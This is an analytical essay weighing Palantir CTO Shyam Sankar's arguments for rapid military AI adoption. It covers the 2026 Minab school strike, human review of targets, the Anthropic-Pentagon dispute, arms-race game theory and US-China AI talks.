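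There is strong evidence that an American missile hit the school, that more than 150 people died, and that the military was working from old information. The role of AI is much less certain. The claim that Maven recommended the site comes from Bloomberg's reporting, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Nobody has shown publicly what Claude contributed, if anything. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that the company did not know how the military had used its models, but that he thought a human had made the final decision. As The Next Web pointed out, it is hard to see how he could be confident of that without knowing how the models were used.

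Albergotti's and Bloomberg's accounts are compatible. People could have put a false entry on the list, software could then have added it to a strike plan, and a smaller staff could have trusted the result.

### Can people check targets at this speed?

Critics of rapid adoption worry more that human approval will become a formality than that a machine will fire by itself. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute warned that targeting could become so fast that human decisions were little more than a "rubber stamp", The Next Web reported. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was Project Maven's founding director, asked, "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?" Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators had very little time to review the intelligence behind each target, and that this would lead to mistakes.

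Sankar's October figure of one person planning 1,000 strikes in four hours illustrates their fear, because it allows an average of 14.4 seconds per strike. He was describing planning, and other people may have examined the targets long before. But if those seconds were also the last chance to notice a school, that would be far too little time.

The amount of checking depends on how commanders use the labour they save. Twenty people working around the clock for a day could give each of 1,000 targets about 29 minutes of staff time, while 200 people could give each nearly five hours. An army that once needed thousands of staff for this work could assign 200 people and still save a great deal of labour. The reported staffing cuts before Minab suggest that the Pentagon did not use the labour it saved for more checks.

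On CBS, Sankar replied that targeting is a process: "People jump immediately to something like AI picking the targets. That's not what's happening." CEOInterviews.AI, a transcript site, summarizes his view in the interview as being that AI carries out effects already defined. His reply answers anyone who thinks Maven chooses whom to kill without human involvement, but not Shanahan or Feldstein, who accept that a person approves each strike and doubt that the approval is worth much. It also understates Maven's role. According to Klare, senior officials said the Pentagon had relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons.

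A better reply would be that AI can do some of the checking. After Minab, Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). In November, TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) described how Palantir was also focusing on civilian protection. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, said such tools were scarce because armed forces seldom requested them.

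This shows both the strength and the weakness of field-to-learn. The military found a fault in use and began to fix it, but only after children at a school had been harmed. Such checks were possible before the war. Field-to-learn also works only if users find out what went wrong, and Lewis warned that a force that does not assess its operations cannot tell whether its tools are helping. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an essay in Foreign Policy in Focus, complained that the Pentagon had no rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm.

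Maven's earlier record is not very reassuring. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined Somalia, where American forces introduced Maven's image recognition in December 2017, and found that civilian harm rose, with no evidence that AI reduced it. The number of strikes that used Maven is secret, so this does not prove that Maven caused the rise. Shabibi also described a 2019 raid in Syria in which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. Helicopters attacked it, killing two men and maiming a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but people drew the wrong conclusion from it.

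### Did the war restore deterrence?

In his March interview with Fox News, Sankar said that 2,000 strikes in 48 hours had "proven the deterrent capability". He has also argued that the war and the American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, earlier in 2026 restored deterrence. Yet also in March, while promoting *Mobilize*, he told reporters that the United States had "lost deterrence". These statements are consistent if the operations proved what American forces can do in a few days but industry still could not support them in a long war, though in that case "restored" is too strong.

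Deterrence is hard to observe because success means that an attack somebody was considering never happens. Iran offers a direct test, and so far it is difficult to call Iran deterred. According to O'Connor, in late November, nearly nine months into the war, Iran was still striking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that entered the Strait of Hormuz, which it had effectively blockaded. This is weak evidence of how China would behave, because a government already under bombardment has less to lose by fighting on than a government at peace has by starting a war.

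Useful evidence about China would show that its leaders had become less confident that an invasion of Taiwan would succeed, or had delayed their preparations, because of what they saw in Iran. The American intelligence assessment of 18 March judged that Chinese officials saw a high risk of failure in invading Taiwan, but it cannot show that the war changed their minds, because it came less than three weeks into the fighting and probably reflected views they already held.

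Sankar has a reasonable argument here, because the war made Maven's speed public. Chinese planners must now assume that American commanders can organise a great many strikes in a day.

It is less clear what the operations in Iran and Venezuela imply for a war over Taiwan, because both countries are far weaker than China. Many of the targets in Iran were fixed sites that analysts had listed in advance, whereas an invasion fleet would be moving. China would also have strong reasons to jam or destroy the satellites and data links that Maven relies on. AI should help most with finding moving targets, but the first day in Iran provided the least evidence about that task. A fast campaign also uses up munitions, and Sankar himself warned that the United States has too few of them for a war with China.

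### Anthropic, the Pentagon and the right to refuse

Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks, through a partnership with Palantir announced in November 2024. It signed a contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The terms barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. When the two sides renegotiated in 2026, the Pentagon wanted to remove those limits and allow "any lawful use". Amodei said he could not "in good conscience" agree, as Fortune (2026) reported.

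The Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" rather than simply looking for another supplier. The designation required every Pentagon vendor to remove Claude from products used in its Pentagon work. President Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California blocked the Pentagon's effort to cut ties, ruling that it violated the company's constitutional rights, but an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the blacklisting while the case continued. As of June, both rulings stood and the lawsuit was still open. Meanwhile, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX agreed to supply their own models for classified work.

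Both sides appealed to democracy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", should decide how the military conducts itself, according to Compact. Amodei replied that AI could undermine democratic values in a narrow set of cases, and that the right long-term answer was for Congress to act. Hegseth is partly right, since a company has no mandate to run a war. But "any lawful use" rules out only what the law prohibits, and Amodei complained that Congress had not caught up with the technology.

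The limits in dispute would probably not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab. Available accounts suggest that a person approved it, in which case it would not have violated a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Critics of Maven were worried about what the military was already doing, rather than the possible future actions that Anthropic was arguing about.

Sankar sided with the government on who should set limits but was milder about the dispute itself. He has described unelected executives setting limits on the armed forces as "tyranny by tech bro". In March he said that working with the Pentagon was in the "national interest" and that he hoped the two sides could settle, Semafor reported. The dispute also put his company in an awkward position, because the Pentagon used Claude mainly through Palantir. "We were stuck in the middle," he told the newsletter Stratechery in October,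 according to *Palantir CTO says he doesn't regret working with Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). He added that many of those involved had probably handled the dispute badly, and that Palantir still worked with Anthropic.

Sankar has warned against private people making such decisions by comparing them to Theodore Hall, a young Manhattan Project physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. The comparison holds in that Hall put his own judgement above his government's on a question of national survival. But Hall acted in secret, broke his obligations and gave a rival government the means to build a bomb, whereas Anthropic refused a contract term in public, gave China nothing and left the Pentagon free to buy elsewhere. A closer match is Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the Manhattan Project in 1944 after concluding that Germany was not building a bomb, which withdrew his help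 from the government without helping its enemies.

Sankar could answer that one physicist was easier to replace than a leading AI model. If only a few companies can make such models and they all insist on the same limits, the government has no other supplier to turn to, and their terms start to have the effect of law. That did not happen in 2026, because three competitors signed.

Before the dispute began, Sankar wrote in Thesis 16 of *The Defense Reformation* that it was "fearmongering" to suggest commercial companies might switch off their products in wartime. Taken literally, he was right about Anthropic, which did not switch Claude off. The military reportedly used Claude in Iran through Maven even as the two sides fought over the contract, and it was the government that ordered it removed. But the underlying worry, that a supplier's views could limit the armed forces at a bad moment,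 turned out to be reasonable. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, admitted that the department had been "single-threaded" on one AI vendor and could not easily turn on other models.

In October, Sankar told CBS that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact. He said it now used models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which users can download and run themselves. His company sells the software that makes switching possible, so he was assessing his own company's work. The change also took months, which might be too long in a war with China.

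If he is right, though, his October statement supports thesis 16 but weakens the claim of "tyranny by tech bro", because a company that the government can replace within months without disrupting operations has very little power over anyone. The Pentagon's response is harder to reconcile with *The Defense Reformation*, in which Sankar blamed a single dominant buyer for driving commercial companies out of defence. The Pentagon clearly used its power as that buyer when it blacklisted a commercial company for refusing to give up terms the Pentagon had already accepted.

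## The arms-race objection and the US-China talks of 2026

The war with Iran tested fast military AI against a much weaker country. China can build comparable systems, and many critics worry that if the United States speeds up, China will too, putting both in more danger. Most of these critics are arguing against the general case for rapid military AI adoption and do not mention Sankar. The exceptions are Connor Echols and Santiago Ramos, who discuss him briefly in a conversation mostly about Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp.

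### Is there a race at all?

Some critics think the race is partly a sales pitch. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies have used the threat of China to argue for military contracts and against regulation. It names Palantir, which won up to $10 billion in Pentagon contracts while pushing for a bigger military AI budget. Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, adds that the Pentagon took an "AI arms race" for granted in a January 2026 memo ordering the forces to become "AI-first". Singh argues that outsiders cannot check which country is ahead, so they must rely on figures from companies that stand to gain.

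A company can profit from a true warning, so the conflict of interest is only weak evidence by itself that the warning is false. Transformer's evidence about China matters more. China's most comprehensive AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most mental work. The Chinese government has also not made a concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a state-led push for AGI would require.

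This is a better argument against the AI labs than against Sankar, who does not think AGI is the goal. In a July 2026 interview with Fox News, republished as *Palantir CTO says the power grid is a bigger AI threat* (2026), he warned against "pining away for a machine god" and compared AI to the early days of electricity. Chinese planners have made the same comparison. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society, a critic of the idea of an AI race, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* that China wants AI in 70 percent of its industry within four or five years. Sankar has not answered Transformer directly, but he could accept its whole account of China and still want the United States to adopt AI faster.

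At the Hudson Institute in March, Sankar said that for the Chinese Communist Party "it's not enough for China to prosper, America must also fail". His example was the smuggling of a fungus that attacks crops. This is weak evidence of the government's intentions unless someone can trace the smuggling to the government, and he did not try to do so.

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, takes a position between the two camps. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he argued that armed forces are competing to adopt a general-purpose technology, but spend far too little on it for this to count as an arms race. American budgets of the time support his argument. According to Transformer, the Pentagon's request for AI in 2024 was $1.8 billion, or about 0.2 percent of a budget of more than $800 billion. But Sankar's programme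 no longer fits this description, because he also wants far more missiles, ships and drones, and has endorsed a military budget of $1.5 trillion, over 80 percent more than Congress allotted for 2023. If China responds in kind, that would be an arms race in the ordinary sense.

### Accidents, and whom to believe about them

Scharre still thinks the competition is dangerous. Militaries that believe they are in a race may cut corners on testing and field systems that fail in unexpected ways. He also worries that military systems could react to one another faster than people can step in, as trading programs have done, causing sudden stock market crashes. Exchanges now halt trading when that happens, but nobody can halt a war in the same way.

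Sankar's main answer is field-to-learn, since he thinks the military finds out where a system breaks by using it. At Hudson he also argued more generally that procurement rules exist to prevent catastrophically bad outcomes, but that nobody can eliminate those without losing the exceptional ones too, so he wants "more variance, not less".

This argument works well for prototypes but badly for systems already in service near Chinese forces. If the Pentagon tries ten designs and keeps the best, the nine failures cost only money. Among deployed systems, the worst one matters most, because it could start a clash by mistake. If each of ten systems has an independent 1 percent chance per year of causing a serious clash, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10 percent a year. Sankar could reply that he wants variety in development and strict testing before use in combat. That would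 answer much of Scharre's worry, but it would also slow adoption.

Sankar also disputes who is qualified to warn about AI. He said at Hudson that the public is listening to AI's inventors when it should listen to the people who use it, such as artillery officers and intensive-care nurses. His example was Galileo, who did not invent the telescope but showed what it could do. By October he was harsher. He called effective altruism, a movement that has put much effort into AI safety, a "millenarian doomsday cult", and described one researcher's 10 percent estimate of the chance that AI ends humanity as theological, Stan reported. He told Stratechery that he objects when people present such beliefs to the public as technical critiques, according to Constantin.

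He has a point about the 10 percent, which nobody can measure. But users are also poor judges of some dangers. An artillery officer can tell whether software saves time, but has no special insight into how a Chinese commander will react to it, or into a failure that happens once in ten thousand uses. Inventors have a mixed record. Sankar often cites the atomic spy Theodore Hall, but other Manhattan Project scientists correctly warned in the Franck Report of June 1945 that the American monopoly would be short and that a nuclear arms race would follow.

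### The security dilemma

Echols, a reporter for the magazine Responsible Statecraft, bases his criticism on the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, so that it responds in kind. In his exchange with Ramos in *What Does Palantir Believe In*, he said that Karp's pursuit of military dominance is likely to set off such a spiral. He quoted Sankar's remark that "there is still evil in the world, and that evil is not us" to illustrate the company's outlook. Echols wants the United States to choose its weapons more carefully rather than stop building them, and to seek limits on autonomous weapons like those Washington and Moscow once negotiated for nuclear weapons.

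Echols goes too far in saying that an adversary will "inevitably" see any military improvement as a threat. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the problem is worst when others cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and when attacking is easier than defending. Sea mines off Taiwan threaten an invasion fleet and little else, but targeting software is closer to Jervis's worst case, which weakens Sankar's argument. The same program could help find an invasion fleet in the Taiwan Strait or missile launchers deep inside China, and Chinese planners cannot tell from outside how it will be used.

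Sankar has partly conceded that China reacts to American pressure. At Hudson he attributed DeepSeek's clever optimisations to its inferior chips, and said American pressure would push China to innovate in other ways too. He still thought easing the pressure would be "a different form of suicide". Graylin agrees that pressure spurs innovation but draws the opposite conclusion. He says limits on chip sales forced DeepSeek to make its models cheaper, while obstacles to studying in America helped it hire top graduates at home. Both men were talking about commercial technology, so this is only indirect evidence about weapons.

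Some researchers think military AI could weaken deterrence even if it works. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND, considered AI that could track an enemy's mobile missiles and submarines. A country that fears losing these weapons in a surprise attack has a reason to use them early, even if the tracking works less well than it believes. Another RAND report, *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, described a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. One game is weak evidence about real governments, but it shows how such escalation could happen.

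The earlier inequality, in which an attack pays if p × G > C, can show the mechanism. It treats peace as worth zero. Suppose instead that Chinese leaders see a chance r of an American surprise attack that would cost them L, and that striking first would remove this danger. They then prefer to attack if

p × G − C > −r × L

If p is 0.4, G is 100 and C is 50, an attack is worth −10, which would normally rule it out. But if r is 0.2 and L is 80, waiting is worth −16, so attacking is the less bad option. American AI could therefore lower p, as Sankar wants, and still make war more likely by raising r.

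Sankar has not addressed this problem directly, and one of his remarks makes it worse. He told the Hudson audience that America's unpredictability was a great advantage, because adversaries could not model what the country would do when it finally reacted. Unpredictability may deter a government from attacking, but it may also convince that government that restraint will not keep it safe. He could answer that the United States has no reason to attack China first. That is probably true, but it would reassure the Chinese government only if that government believed it.

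### A two-state example

A simple game shows when speed is the right choice. Two states each choose either to be cautious, which means testing military AI thoroughly and accepting limits on it, or to be fast. The table gives invented payoffs for one state, and the other state faces the same choices.

| | Rival is cautious | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Cautious** | 3 | 0 |
| **Fast** | 4 or 2 | 1 |

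The outcome depends on how much a state gets by racing ahead of a cautious rival. If it gets 4, racing is always better, because a state gets 4 instead of 3 when its rival is cautious, and 1 instead of 0 when its rival races. Both states therefore race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both were cautious. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If racing ahead yields only 2, perhaps because the lead is short or untested systems cause accidents, the best choice depends on the probability q that the rival is cautious. Caution yields 3q on average, and speed yields 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, so caution is better when q is above one half. At q = 0.4, caution yields 1.2 and speed 1.4, so a state that would rather be cautious races out of distrust. If inspections raised q to 0.7, caution would yield 2.1 and speed 1.7, so verification can change the decision without changing what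 either side wants.

Sankar's advice to move fast whatever China does depends on the first version of the game, though only China's payoffs need to match it. If China gains 4 by racing ahead, it will race whatever the United States does, and the United States should then race too, since 1 is better than 0. If Sankar is right that the Chinese Communist Party needs America to fail, China would be in this position. In the second version, he would have to show that China is more likely to race than to hold back.

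Some evidence suggests that China can be cautious. Graylin says China regulates AI more heavily than the United States or even Europe, and that its internet regulator has checked more than 700 models before release. But these controls, like the draft rules of 2023, cover products for the public, and Sankar's argument depends on what the Chinese military will do.

Verification can help even in the first version if the game repeats. Suppose each side responds to cheating by racing from then on. A cheater gets 4 once and 1 a year afterwards, instead of 3 every year. Restraint is then the better choice if each side can detect cheating and values next year's payoff at more than a third of this year's. The argument fails if a single lead would be decisive, as people who expect a sudden leap to superhuman AI sometimes suppose. Sankar rejects talk of such a leap, so he can't easily use it as an argument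 against an agreement.

At Hudson, Sankar said Chinese models were "essentially stolen through distillation". Elbaum (2026) similarly warns in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that adversaries need not break into the Pentagon if they can copy the public models on which its systems rely. If so, building a better model gives the United States a shorter lead, and it gains less by racing ahead. Nicholas Marwell, a technical lead at Anthropic, points out that distillation can copy only the current frontier, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic核心技术负责人称蒸馏会毁掉前沿研发，中美AI竞赛不会单边暂停* (2026). A Chinese industry that relied on copying would therefore have less to copy if American labs slowed down, which weakens Sankar's earlier argument that China would leap ahead during a pause.

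China probably does not depend on copying to that extent. Graylin says a Chinese food delivery company trained a very large model on 50,000 Huawei chips and ended up only a few months behind the American leaders. That doesn't rule out distillation, but it shows that China can train large models without American chips. According to Constantin's summary, Sankar told Stratechery in October that Chinese labs were behind "for now" and that he expected them to stop releasing their models for download once they felt they had caught up.

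Distillation does less to erode a lead in military adoption, because copying a model does not copy the data links, trained officers and habits that make it useful in a war. Sebastian Mallaby, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"* (2026), likewise suggests that the contest may depend more on putting AI to work than on building the smartest model. This supports Sankar's emphasis on adoption, but it also means that the reward for racing could be close to 4 in military adoption even if it is close to 2 in training new models. An agreement to slow training might therefore be easier to reach than one to slow military use.

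### When a rival expects its chances to fall

A build-up takes time, and the rival can see it happening. In the earlier example, Chinese leaders expected their chance of success to fall from 0.55 to 0.4, so an attack worth 5 at first would later be worth −10. If they expected their chance to rise to 0.65 instead, the attack would later be worth 15, and they would have a reason to wait. James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that when a state starts a war because it expects its odds to worsen, the cause is a commitment problem: the side that is growing stronger cannot convincingly promise not to use its strength later.

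Falling odds of success do not by themselves give China a reason to hurry. If the odds drop from 0.45 to 0.3, for example, an attack would not be worthwhile even today. The seriousness of the problem therefore depends on whether deterrence works now. If Sankar is right that the United States has lost it, highly public rearmament is risky, because Chinese leaders may already consider their odds good enough to attack. If American intelligence agencies are right that Chinese officials expect an invasion to carry a high risk of failure, rearmament is safer but also less urgent.

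Hal Brands and Michael Beckley's *Danger Zone* (2022) gives Sankar's case some support. It argues that China's power is near its peak and that its leaders may act before it declines, and it recommends quick measures that use existing weapons. Software fits this advice better than new shipyards do. Sankar has not discussed the timing problem in these terms, but he could argue that AI reaches the forces fast enough to close the dangerous gap while factories catch up.

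### The US-China talks

For much of 2026, American officials talked about AI mainly as a contest. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting another country set the global standard. But Transformer noted a Wall Street Journal report that the American and Chinese governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side. After a summit in September, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

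Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

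In November 2024 President Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that in writing. Bessent's version covers far more decisions but is much vaguer. "Involved" could mean a commander who studies each target or one who approves a long list in a few minutes. Inspectors would also struggle to verify compliance. They can count missile silos from space, but a weapon that waits for human approval looks the same as one that does not, and an operator may be able to change the setting in seconds. In the game above, such a promise does little to raise q.

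The incident channel may be more useful, because it doesn't require either side to trust the other's promises. If an autonomous drone strays or fires by mistake, a quick explanation could prevent retaliation, though the channel would not slow the arms race itself.

No response from Sankar to the September dialogue or the Shenzhen talks had come to light by early December. He could probably accept Bessent's wording without changing his programme, because he already says that AI should support human judgement and does not pick targets. A stricter rule, such as a minimum time for reviewing each target, would be harder to accept. His remark at Hudson that America should ask "what sort of deals" it can even have with the Chinese Communist Party suggests he would be sceptical of any agreement that relied on trust. Not everyone on the American right shares that scepticism. Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican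 congressman, urged Congress in late November to work towards a global solution, according to CBS News' *GOP Rep. Fitzpatrick warns of a "very, very dangerous place"* (2026).

### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making AI systems behave as their developers intend). Smaller research projects continue. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI.

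This was a small, voluntary, one-sided slowdown. Huxiu reported that Marwell and his colleague Sholto Douglas had earlier said that any real slowdown had to be global and trustworthy, and that it would be unacceptable for the United States to slow down while China continued. The delay is consistent with that view if six weeks is too short to count as a real slowdown. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. On that estimate, the delay gives the world very little extra time and China very little advantage.

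The delay does show that a company can spend time on security without waiting for a treaty. In 2023, Jason Matheny considered better security the strongest argument for a pause, and it would also help protect the American lead that Sankar cares about.

Sankar had no reported response to this either. His best-known comment on slowing down is from the July interview, where he said that "the only threat to AI generating prosperity for America is suicide, not homicide". He was talking about the economy, and the obstacles he meant were a shortage of electrical power and local opposition to data centres, which stood at 70 percent in a Fox News poll. Sankar called some of the fear on social media "a Chinese psyop", but the article gives no evidence for this. Residents also have ordinary reasons to object, such as noise, water use and higher electricity bills.

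He could apply the same argument to Anthropic and call any voluntary delay self-harm. But in the July interview he also said that "the AI we have is powerful enough" to have created more prosperity already, and blamed the shortfall on a lack of national will to spread it through the economy. If that is also true of the armed forces, they have plenty to do with existing models, and a six-week wait for one company's next model should do them little harm. By Sankar's account, the Pentagon had already stopped using that company's models.
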